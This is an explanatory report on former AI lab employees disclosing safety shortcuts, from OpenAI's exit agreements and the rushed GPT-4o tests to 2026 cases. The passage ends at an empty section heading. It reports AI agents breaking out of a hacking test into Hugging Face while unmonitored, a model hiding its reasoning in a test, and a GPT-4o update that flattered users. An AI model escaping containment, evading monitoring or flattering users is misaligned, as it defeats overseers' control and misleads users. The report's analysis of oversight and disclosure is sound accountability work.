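# When former AI lab employees disclose past safety shortcuts: effects on reputation, regulation and later reporting

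## What counts as disclosing a past safety shortcut

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. Kokotajlo was alleging a *safety shortcut*, which means that somebody skipped, compressed or overrode a safety step that a developer had promised or that its own rules required.

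A *discloser* is anyone who reveals such a shortcut outside the company, whether or not a law protects them. *Whistleblower* is a narrower legal term for someone whose report a statute protects or rewards. Many disclosers are not whistleblowers in that sense, because most of these statutes concern law-breaking, and a company that breaks its own promise may not have broken the law.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders rarely see these tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that most of what the public knows about a developer's practices comes from the developer itself. Employees who speak up are an exception. Their effect depends on what happens to the company's reputation,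 what officials do next, and how the remaining employees react. If those employees see a discloser suffer and report less as a result, the drop in reporting is called a *chilling effect*. They might also report more after seeing a discloser come through unharmed.

### What the developer promised

Judging whether a safety test was too short requires a standard. For the large developers, that standard is usually a *safety framework*, the developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards must precede training or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. If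 a model reaches "High", for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological threat, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

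Some decisions that sound like shortcuts may not be. For example, the framework allows leadership to reject the advisory group's advice. Releasing a model before anyone had run the required tests would clearly breach it. Hurried tests are harder to classify, because OpenAI commits to measuring models before deployment but also argues for faster, scalable tests, with deeper examinations only occasionally.

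The promises also change. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular use). Fortune (2025) reported that he called this a quiet reduction of the company's commitments, though he was glad overall to see the update. Adler revealed no secret, since the document was public. But the change affects how to judge a later disclosure, because skipping such a test broke a rule in March 2025 but not in May.

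eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety rules, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. In November, OpenAI described the newer rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The wording still leaves gaps, because OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. A former employee who showed that a model had advanced without any review would have shown a breach, but one who showed only that the advisory group never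 saw the model might not have.

Other developers' frameworks differ in how easily an outsider could catch a breach. METR, a *third-party evaluator* (an outside organisation that a developer lets examine its models or safety practices), compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes the shared provisions on oversight and updating as "intentions", and found that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most others do. A discloser could presumably prove that a developer missed a numerical benchmark more easily than that it failed to act on an intention.

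### Events, practices and warnings

Kokotajlo's claim about Bing and the report that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week in 2024 both concern specific past events. Records can settle such claims. Dated test logs, the release approval and the version of the framework then in force would confirm a shortcut or, if they showed that the full tests had ended before the launch, refute it. But the company holds these records. Kokotajlo was also passing on what colleagues believed, which is weaker evidence than an account from someone who ran the tests or saw them cancelled.

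That is why disclosures need *corroboration*, which is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the person who made it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Months earlier two employees had e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report carried in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages, so the evidence that the employees gave a warning does not rest on memory alone. The e-mails do not corroborate the claim that the monitoring fell short, because the employees making that claim wrote them. The monitoring records would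 show whether it did. When the only evidence of an event is in one person's memory, notes or files, that person holds the *sole record* of it.

David Robinson made a claim about a standing practice at OpenAI, where he spent three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He says the company hurries from launch to launch and fails to reach "the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and this and Robinson's claim could both be true.

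No single document would be enough to decide between them, but evidence from across the 12 launches might be. It would include the days allowed for testing at each launch, how often leadership rejected safety advice, how many problems surfaced only after release, and whether people from different teams describe the same pressure without having discussed it with each other. If testing time held steady while the models grew no harder to test, Robinson's charge would look weak. Part of his charge can't be checked this way, because he also objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's declared approach of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. A company that does this openly is keeping its word, so here Robinson is criticizing the policy itself rather than alleging a shortcut.

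Other statements are warnings about the future. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned in a public thread on X that AI could kill everyone. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives his words as "kill us all in a decade", while Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* has "by the end of the decade", which is several years sooner. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to Financial Express, critics respond that nobody can verify or disprove such claims.

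The critics are partly right. No test log would confirm Irving's 50% estimate, and humanity's survival would not refute it, since he gives survival even odds. People can still examine the reasons behind a forecast, such as the measured abilities of current models or failures of control in tests, but neither the forecast nor those reasons show whether a company skipped a safety step. According to the same newspaper, Anthropic later put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, so Coxon was hardly exposing a danger that his employer denied.

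The press often uses "whistleblowing" for all of these. Kokotajlo helped organise "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He told The New York Times about an event (the Bing release) and a practice (OpenAI was "recklessly racing"), while the letter was about future risks. Platformer called the signatories whistleblowers in its headline but warned readers hoping for startling allegations that they would be disappointed, because it could find only one specific complaint. It expected people to see in the letter whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement. That prediction seems fair for any disclosure that offers little to check.

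### Where a former employee can take it

The company's board is the closest recipient of a disclosure. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety decisions. A board can ask for records that no outsider will get, but it doesn't have to publish what it finds. Companies also run internal reporting channels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", based on a passage offering employees such channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation. The quoted passage is a written policy and gives no evidence of how the channels work in practice. It also refers only to "employees", so it is unclear whether it covers people who have left.

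A regulator can often demand documents if it has a law to enforce. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that polices products, when someone infringes the Act. But a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may not break any existing law, Bommasani and colleagues warn, so a regulator may be unable to act.

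Legislators can call witnesses and question executives in public even when no violation has occurred. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...* (2026).

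The Axios sources went to a journalist, who can examine documents, ask the company for its side and withhold their names. Even with as many as two dozen sources, anonymity means readers can't tell how many watched a model hide its reasoning in a test and how many heard about it from a colleague.

A discloser can also go straight to the public, as Coxon did on X and Robinson did in a signed essay. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that this works partly because companies fear that their remaining staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. This is plausible, but Wiblin is campaigning for more of this pressure, so his high opinion of its record needs checking against cases.

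People often use several channels in turn. The two OpenAI employees wrote to executives first, and their messages reached reporters months later.

### What changes when the employee leaves

For someone still at the company, the obvious threat is dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether this was *retaliation*, which means a penalty for reporting, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or a blocked share sale. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger legal protection, think this uncertainty itself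 sends a message to the remaining employees. That would be a chilling effect, though they infer it from the case and do not measure it.

A former employee can no longer be fired but may still have a lot of money at stake. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he had nearly $2 million in *vested equity*, which is company shares or units that an employee has already earned. He put it at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement clause*, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company, even by citing public facts. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Even without such a clause, a private company can often decide when shareholders may sell, which gives it leverage over people who left years ago.

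A *confidentiality agreement*, a different contract term, forbids a person to reveal the company's non-public information. Someone bound only by confidentiality may call a former employer reckless but may not release the test results that would show it. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this restriction, and Platformer offered it as one possible reason their charges seemed so poorly supported. That may well be the reason, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a person lacks evidence or is forbidden to reveal it.

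Non-disclosure agreements continue to bind employees after they leave. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, told the press how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. According to Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he was among the first technology insiders to risk liability for breaking such agreements, and federal inquiries followed. Legal protection for AI employees is still patchy. Late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed who is eligible for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill that would cover former employees and contractors was still pending when The Legal 500 published *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

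References also matter, because the field has few large employers and a former employee's next manager may well know the last one. Employees return their laptops when they leave, so they can no longer look up the date of a test or find the message in which someone objected to it. Keeping copies would probably have breached their confidentiality agreements. Former employees are freer to talk than current ones, but without these records they have more difficulty proving what they say.

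### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Case reports give the most detail about what disclosure does, but they cover only disclosures that became news. Sworn and official records carry penalties for lying, but they cover only what a lawyer or committee chose to ask. Legal texts set out a person's rights but don't show whether anyone can use them. Polls and share prices move for many reasons, so the effect of one disclosure is hard to isolate. Statistical studies of whistleblowing come mostly from other industries and leave out wrongdoing that nobody reported. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their stakes are far below $2 million. Surveys record what people expect they would do. Formal models depend on the motives their builders assume.

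## Case reports from 2024 and 2025

Most of the public disclosures in these two years were about OpenAI. The first to draw wide attention concerned contracts that had discouraged former employees from speaking at all. These contracts affect how to read the later cases, because a former employee who kept quiet until late May 2024 may simply have been protecting their savings.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

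On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. According to her account, which Futurism quoted at length, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, and anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

The threat depended on two sets of documents. The incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity gave the company broad power over units that employees had already earned. OpenAI also gave departing employees a release agreement containing the clause, and later conceded that it may have told people they had to sign to keep their units. Business Insider points out that people who join start-ups often accept lower salaries, hoping their equity will pay off years later. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back pay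 for work already done. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. He posted that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). His refusal gave reporters a named example, but Piper had seen the contract, so the story didn't depend on Kokotajlo's word.

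Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within a day. He confirmed that the provision existed and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). He also wrote that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening".

Five days after its first report, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature was on the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023. It shows that he approved the power over equity, but not that he had read the passages creating it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that also leaked to Vox that the provision dated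 from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which would mean that some people in management knew before Vox published.

A threat to cancel equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, and that may well be true.

The company reversed its position on 23 May. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes a memo in which it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release the people already bound by it, except where the clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers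 From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of former employees. Confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that it was unclear whether someone who had refused to sign would get their equity back, but the memo's wording seems to cover that case. In June, after CNBC reported that OpenAI could still exclude former employees from share sales, the company said it would let them sell on the same terms as current staff.

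The promises about vested equity and non-disparagement still appear to be in effect. Robinson's signed essay against OpenAI is consistent with that, though it can't show what other people agreed to when they left.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after the memo, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 13 signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law would not be enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

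They made four requests of the companies:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. Let employees raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
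4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth proposal would have changed the most, because it would have limited the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI left in place in May. The signatories said employees should be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and should try that process first once it did.

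The letter came with no documents, and at least one signatory did not mean it as an accusation. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said on X that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) lists Anthropic among their employers, but Nanda's earlier job is the letter's only visible link to that company.

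Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. That fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, although a person might also stay anonymous to avoid awkwardness with colleagues.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new board committee on safety. Google declined to comment. The second request called for a channel to regulators and independent experts, and a hotline run by the company falls well short of that.

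OpenAI had granted most of the first request before the letter appeared. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He said Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June, three days before the letter, so the scandal over OpenAI's contracts is more likely than the letter to have prompted the change. No company appears to have accepted the fourth request.

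### The week of tests on GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, three anonymous people told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. The tests were the first big use of the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before they began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said, though the staff had expected the model to pass.

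OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's side, said that in April he had seen that time would be short and had agreed a fallback with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks, booked human evaluators in different cities, and warned the internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The tests then took one week, which he considered sufficient. But he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", and said that the team had afterwards resolved, "Let's not do it again."

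This admission corroborates the main claim better than the anonymous critics could, because it came from someone defending the company. Both sides agree that OpenAI compressed a test its own rules required, but they disagree about whether the testers finished.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), describes rushed safety testing of GPT-4o. Its source said that the safety teams had nine days, that people worked more than 20 hours a day, and that Murati refused their pleas for more time. OpenAI wanted to launch the day before Google's developer conference. By this account, the tests were neither complete nor fully verified at launch, although the preliminary finding was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views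 or get them to act.

The difference between ratings mattered because the framework then in force allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published nearly three months after the launch, rated persuasion "borderline medium" and the other three risk categories low. If the researcher's "high" rating was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own framework barred from release. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Safe use by the public is weak evidence, because people whom a chatbot had convinced of something false would have no reason to report it. An outside review of the two sets of persuasion tests could settle which rating was right. OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer covers persuasion, so the same finding would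 no longer block a release.

The system card also records that more than 100 outside testers examined versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. This is compatible with the one-week figure, which refers only to the framework's own evaluations. The testing after launch does not prove that OpenAI released something untested, because the last phase used the new voice mode, which the company had not yet released. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI delayed the voice mode for safety tests.

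Held promised more time for testing in future, but OpenAI seems to have kept that promise poorly. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of Murati's teams thought the o1 model wasn't ready when OpenAI released it in September 2024, that the company overruled them, and that it was still refining the model weeks later. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's safety committee, replied that the o1 release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations". By 2026 executives were again putting release dates first when employees raised concerns about testing, according to the New York Times report on the ignored warnings, which the Indian newspaper DT Next also carried. OpenAI responded, among other things, that it had slowed some of its development.

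### Jan Leike and William Saunders

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Both resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch. Leike then wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Leike's complaint about computing power is easier to test than his complaint about culture. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. A few days after Leike's posts, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. All the sources were anonymous and some may have been Leike's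 colleagues, so their accounts may not be independent of his. OpenAI has not published its allocation records, which would show who was right.

In his first reply, Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". But OpenAI broke up Leike's team less than a year after announcing it and moved some of its members elsewhere. The four-year promise of computing power for the team therefore lapsed in practice. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of the month. This gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, though he could equally have made the move because he believed what he had written.

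Saunders, a research engineer, had resigned in February. In a podcast interview that July he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, and said he hadn't wanted to end up working on "the Titanic of AI". The Washington Post quoted him in its report on GPT-4o, but he was describing earlier work. He had left about three months before that launch and can't have seen the tests. If he was right, the rushed testing in May fit an existing pattern. In the interview he gave no dates or documents that would let an outsider check a particular launch, and OpenAI has no specific reply to him on record. He later repeated his concerns to a Senate subcommittee.

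In August 2024, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Kokotajlo, a former researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. By October, Kahn and colleagues were giving the figure for OpenAI's "safety researchers" without attributing it to anyone, and Fortune (2024) wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of the safety-focused staff had gone. The estimate may be correct, but repeating it did not corroborate it, and readers who saw it in all three articles could easily have thought that it had three sources.

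### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, lost his job in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. In June he gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared it with some board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. The company later fired him over a different document, a set of ideas on safety and security he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to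 a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that these "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security.

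The same New York Times report partly supported Aschenbrenner. In early 2023 a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the police, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined.

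None of this shows why OpenAI fired him. Both accounts say that he shared a document with outsiders and had earlier complained about security, but they differ over which led to the dismissal. The best evidence for his version is a conversation in which, he says, the company cited the memo, but the public knows about that conversation only through him. The company could also have had more than one motive. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders but had not already annoyed management, but only the company could supply those cases.

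His dismissal led to no announced change of policy. In October 2026, after firing three more safety researchers, OpenAI wrote that it had never terminated employees "for raising concerns", a claim that also covers his case. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company again cited the handling of sensitive information, and the three researchers dispute its explanation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

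### From months of testing to days

The most detailed disclosures of 2025 concerned how long OpenAI tested its models and which versions it tested. In April the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Some people testing a new model called o3 had less than a week, whereas GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. If so, even a careful test could miss a danger if it lasted only a few days.

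OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency gains could account for much of the fall. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation helps less when the testers don't yet know what to ask, as seems to have happened with the late discoveries in GPT-4.

Within a week, the third-party evaluator METR published a report on o3 that partly corroborated the claims. METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around it, and that more effort might have brought out stronger performance. This on-the-record, first-hand account supports the claim that outside testers had little time with o3, but not the claims about OpenAI's internal teams.

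Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a narrower charge that outsiders could check. OpenAI had committed to testing specially fine-tuned versions of its models. A model may do badly on a biology task simply because nobody has trained it for that task, but a malicious user with some data and money could supply the training. Testing only the ordinary version would then understate the danger. Adler found from OpenAI's published safety reports that the company had done this testing only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. The reports for newer models, such as o1 and o3-mini, included no such results.

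Adler relied on public evidence rather than leaked documents or his own memory, so anyone could repeat his search. However, OpenAI might have run the tests without reporting them, so the missing results don't prove that it skipped them. Adler allowed for this when he told the Financial Times that the commitment had set a high bar, but that the public deserved to know if the company wasn't following through.

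OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that its methods were the best it could manage. It did not provide the missing results. Days later it dropped the requirement in its April 2025 framework, making this the commitment in these cases that most clearly no longer applies.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes ran safety tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical". That may be true of a given model, but outsiders can't check without test results for the released version.

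In the same month, OpenAI itself confirmed that it had overridden a warning. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Users noticed at once, and the company began withdrawing the update within three days. In a public review in early May, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It launched the update anyway because its numerical tests and user trials looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without numbers to back them. Millions of people could see this fault without a leak from an employee, whereas outsiders have no such way of noticing that a test for biological weapons ended too soon.

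### The people who said nothing

These records show that people made the claims and that OpenAI responded, in a few cases conceding part of them. They contain almost nothing about employees who saw a shortcut and told no one.

Jacob Hilton is a partial exception. In May 2024, after OpenAI released him from his agreement, he wrote on X that he had signed it a little over a year earlier only to keep his vested equity. The clause had therefore led at least one person to sign. OpenAI sent its memo to former employees individually but has not said how many had signed.

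OpenAI's size is little help in estimating how many employees knew of safety shortcuts but stayed silent. The company grew from fewer than 800 employees in November 2023 to nearly 1,800 by the following October, according to Kahn and colleagues, and perhaps two dozen people spoke up in these cases, including those who did so anonymously. Most of the others never worked on a safety test and had nothing to report. An estimate would have to start with the people who ran those tests, for example through an anonymous survey asking everyone who tested GPT-4o what they saw and whom they told.

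Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Few such accounts came from Google DeepMind or Meta in these two years. Their tests may have run on time, or their former employees may have had more to lose by talking.

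## Case reports from 2026

Critics in 2024 and 2025 had mostly warned that hurried tests might miss a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to explain how the test itself had gone wrong, and it published a good deal about what had happened, which made employees' claims about its testing easier to check.

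### Staff accounts of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI made its own admissions before employees' accounts reached the press. On 26 August it published a report on the breach, which Metz and Stone summarise in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The models had used a software vulnerability to reach the open internet by 26 May, more than a month before the break-in, and an internal team had noticed. The models were running without the systems that normally review and block risky actions, because OpenAI wanted to see how far their hacking abilities went and expected the isolated test area to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's concession that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

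The staff accounts followed on 29 September in a New York Times report, also carried by The Straits Times. The two employees who had warned executives by e-mail said that OpenAI had added no security measures in response. Employees also told the paper that colleagues had raised concerns about the tests for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. The employees named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, as the people who made many daily security decisions.

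Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published reply, he did not dispute the e-mails or the claim that executives had put the release date first.

OpenAI's own findings support part of what the employees said. According to the New York Times report, as reprinted by DT Next, a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time, as you would expect if monitoring was limited. The May episode fits their account less well because a team did see the models reach the internet, so the company's response failed rather than its monitoring.

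If OpenAI's procedures required closer monitoring of such tests, executives took a safety shortcut by overriding that requirement to meet a release date. Neither side has cited such a requirement, and without one the executives made a bad decision but did not break a commitment.

Hindsight also makes the two employees look better. After a disaster, reporters look for earlier warnings, and they rarely write about warnings that no harm followed. Ignoring these two looks reckless if OpenAI executives receive only a few like them a year, but if they receive hundreds, the failure may have been in sorting them. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised in the first half of 2026 and what it did about each.

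Some support came from people outside the company. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported that a flaw could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Its report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. These complaints concern the security of OpenAI's own systems and products rather than the testing of its models, but they describe the same slow or irritated reception and don't depend on any employee's word.

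Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, told the Times that "very bad security" and sloppy training made this largely the company's own problem, but added that other companies were not much better. He can't have seen the 2026 tests, so his remark is an informed opinion, not a second account of events.

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. The New York Times published the employees' accounts a day later, so they can't have caused the decision unless executives knew that the article was coming. The breach and the further incidents that OpenAI had disclosed since then are more obvious causes.

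### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 9 September (the previous evening in the United States). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its general abilities from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, quotes his main charge, that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are racing towards AI that improves itself.

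Coxon's posts mostly warned about the future and named no test that Anthropic had skipped. His job let him see up close how fast the models were improving, but not necessarily whether the safety testers had enough time. Steven Adler had left OpenAI with a similar warning about a "risky gamble" in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Three months later he added a charge that outsiders could check, about missing tests, unlike anything in Coxon's posts.

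The public record did support one part of Coxon's argument. Both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. These admissions show that containment failed, but they don't establish his explanation that it failed because the companies were racing.

Coxon seems to have acted partly on evidence from outside his own employer. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that METR's account of the Hugging Face breach shocked him and that he resigned days later. If so, one published investigation helped prompt a disclosure at a different company, which is the opposite of a chilling effect, though this is a single case.

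Anthropic did not immediately comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two current employees, whom the AP could identify as staff, replied to Coxon's thread in agreement. Only one current employee had signed the Right to Warn letter by name in 2024.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam Altman endorsed "pacing", meaning slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can catch up. Coxon's thread, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, probably added pressure. But according to the NPR report on KJZZ, over a thousand staff at the leading companies had already signed a letter in July calling for such a slowdown. The executives might well have endorsed pacing without him.

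### David Robinson's essay

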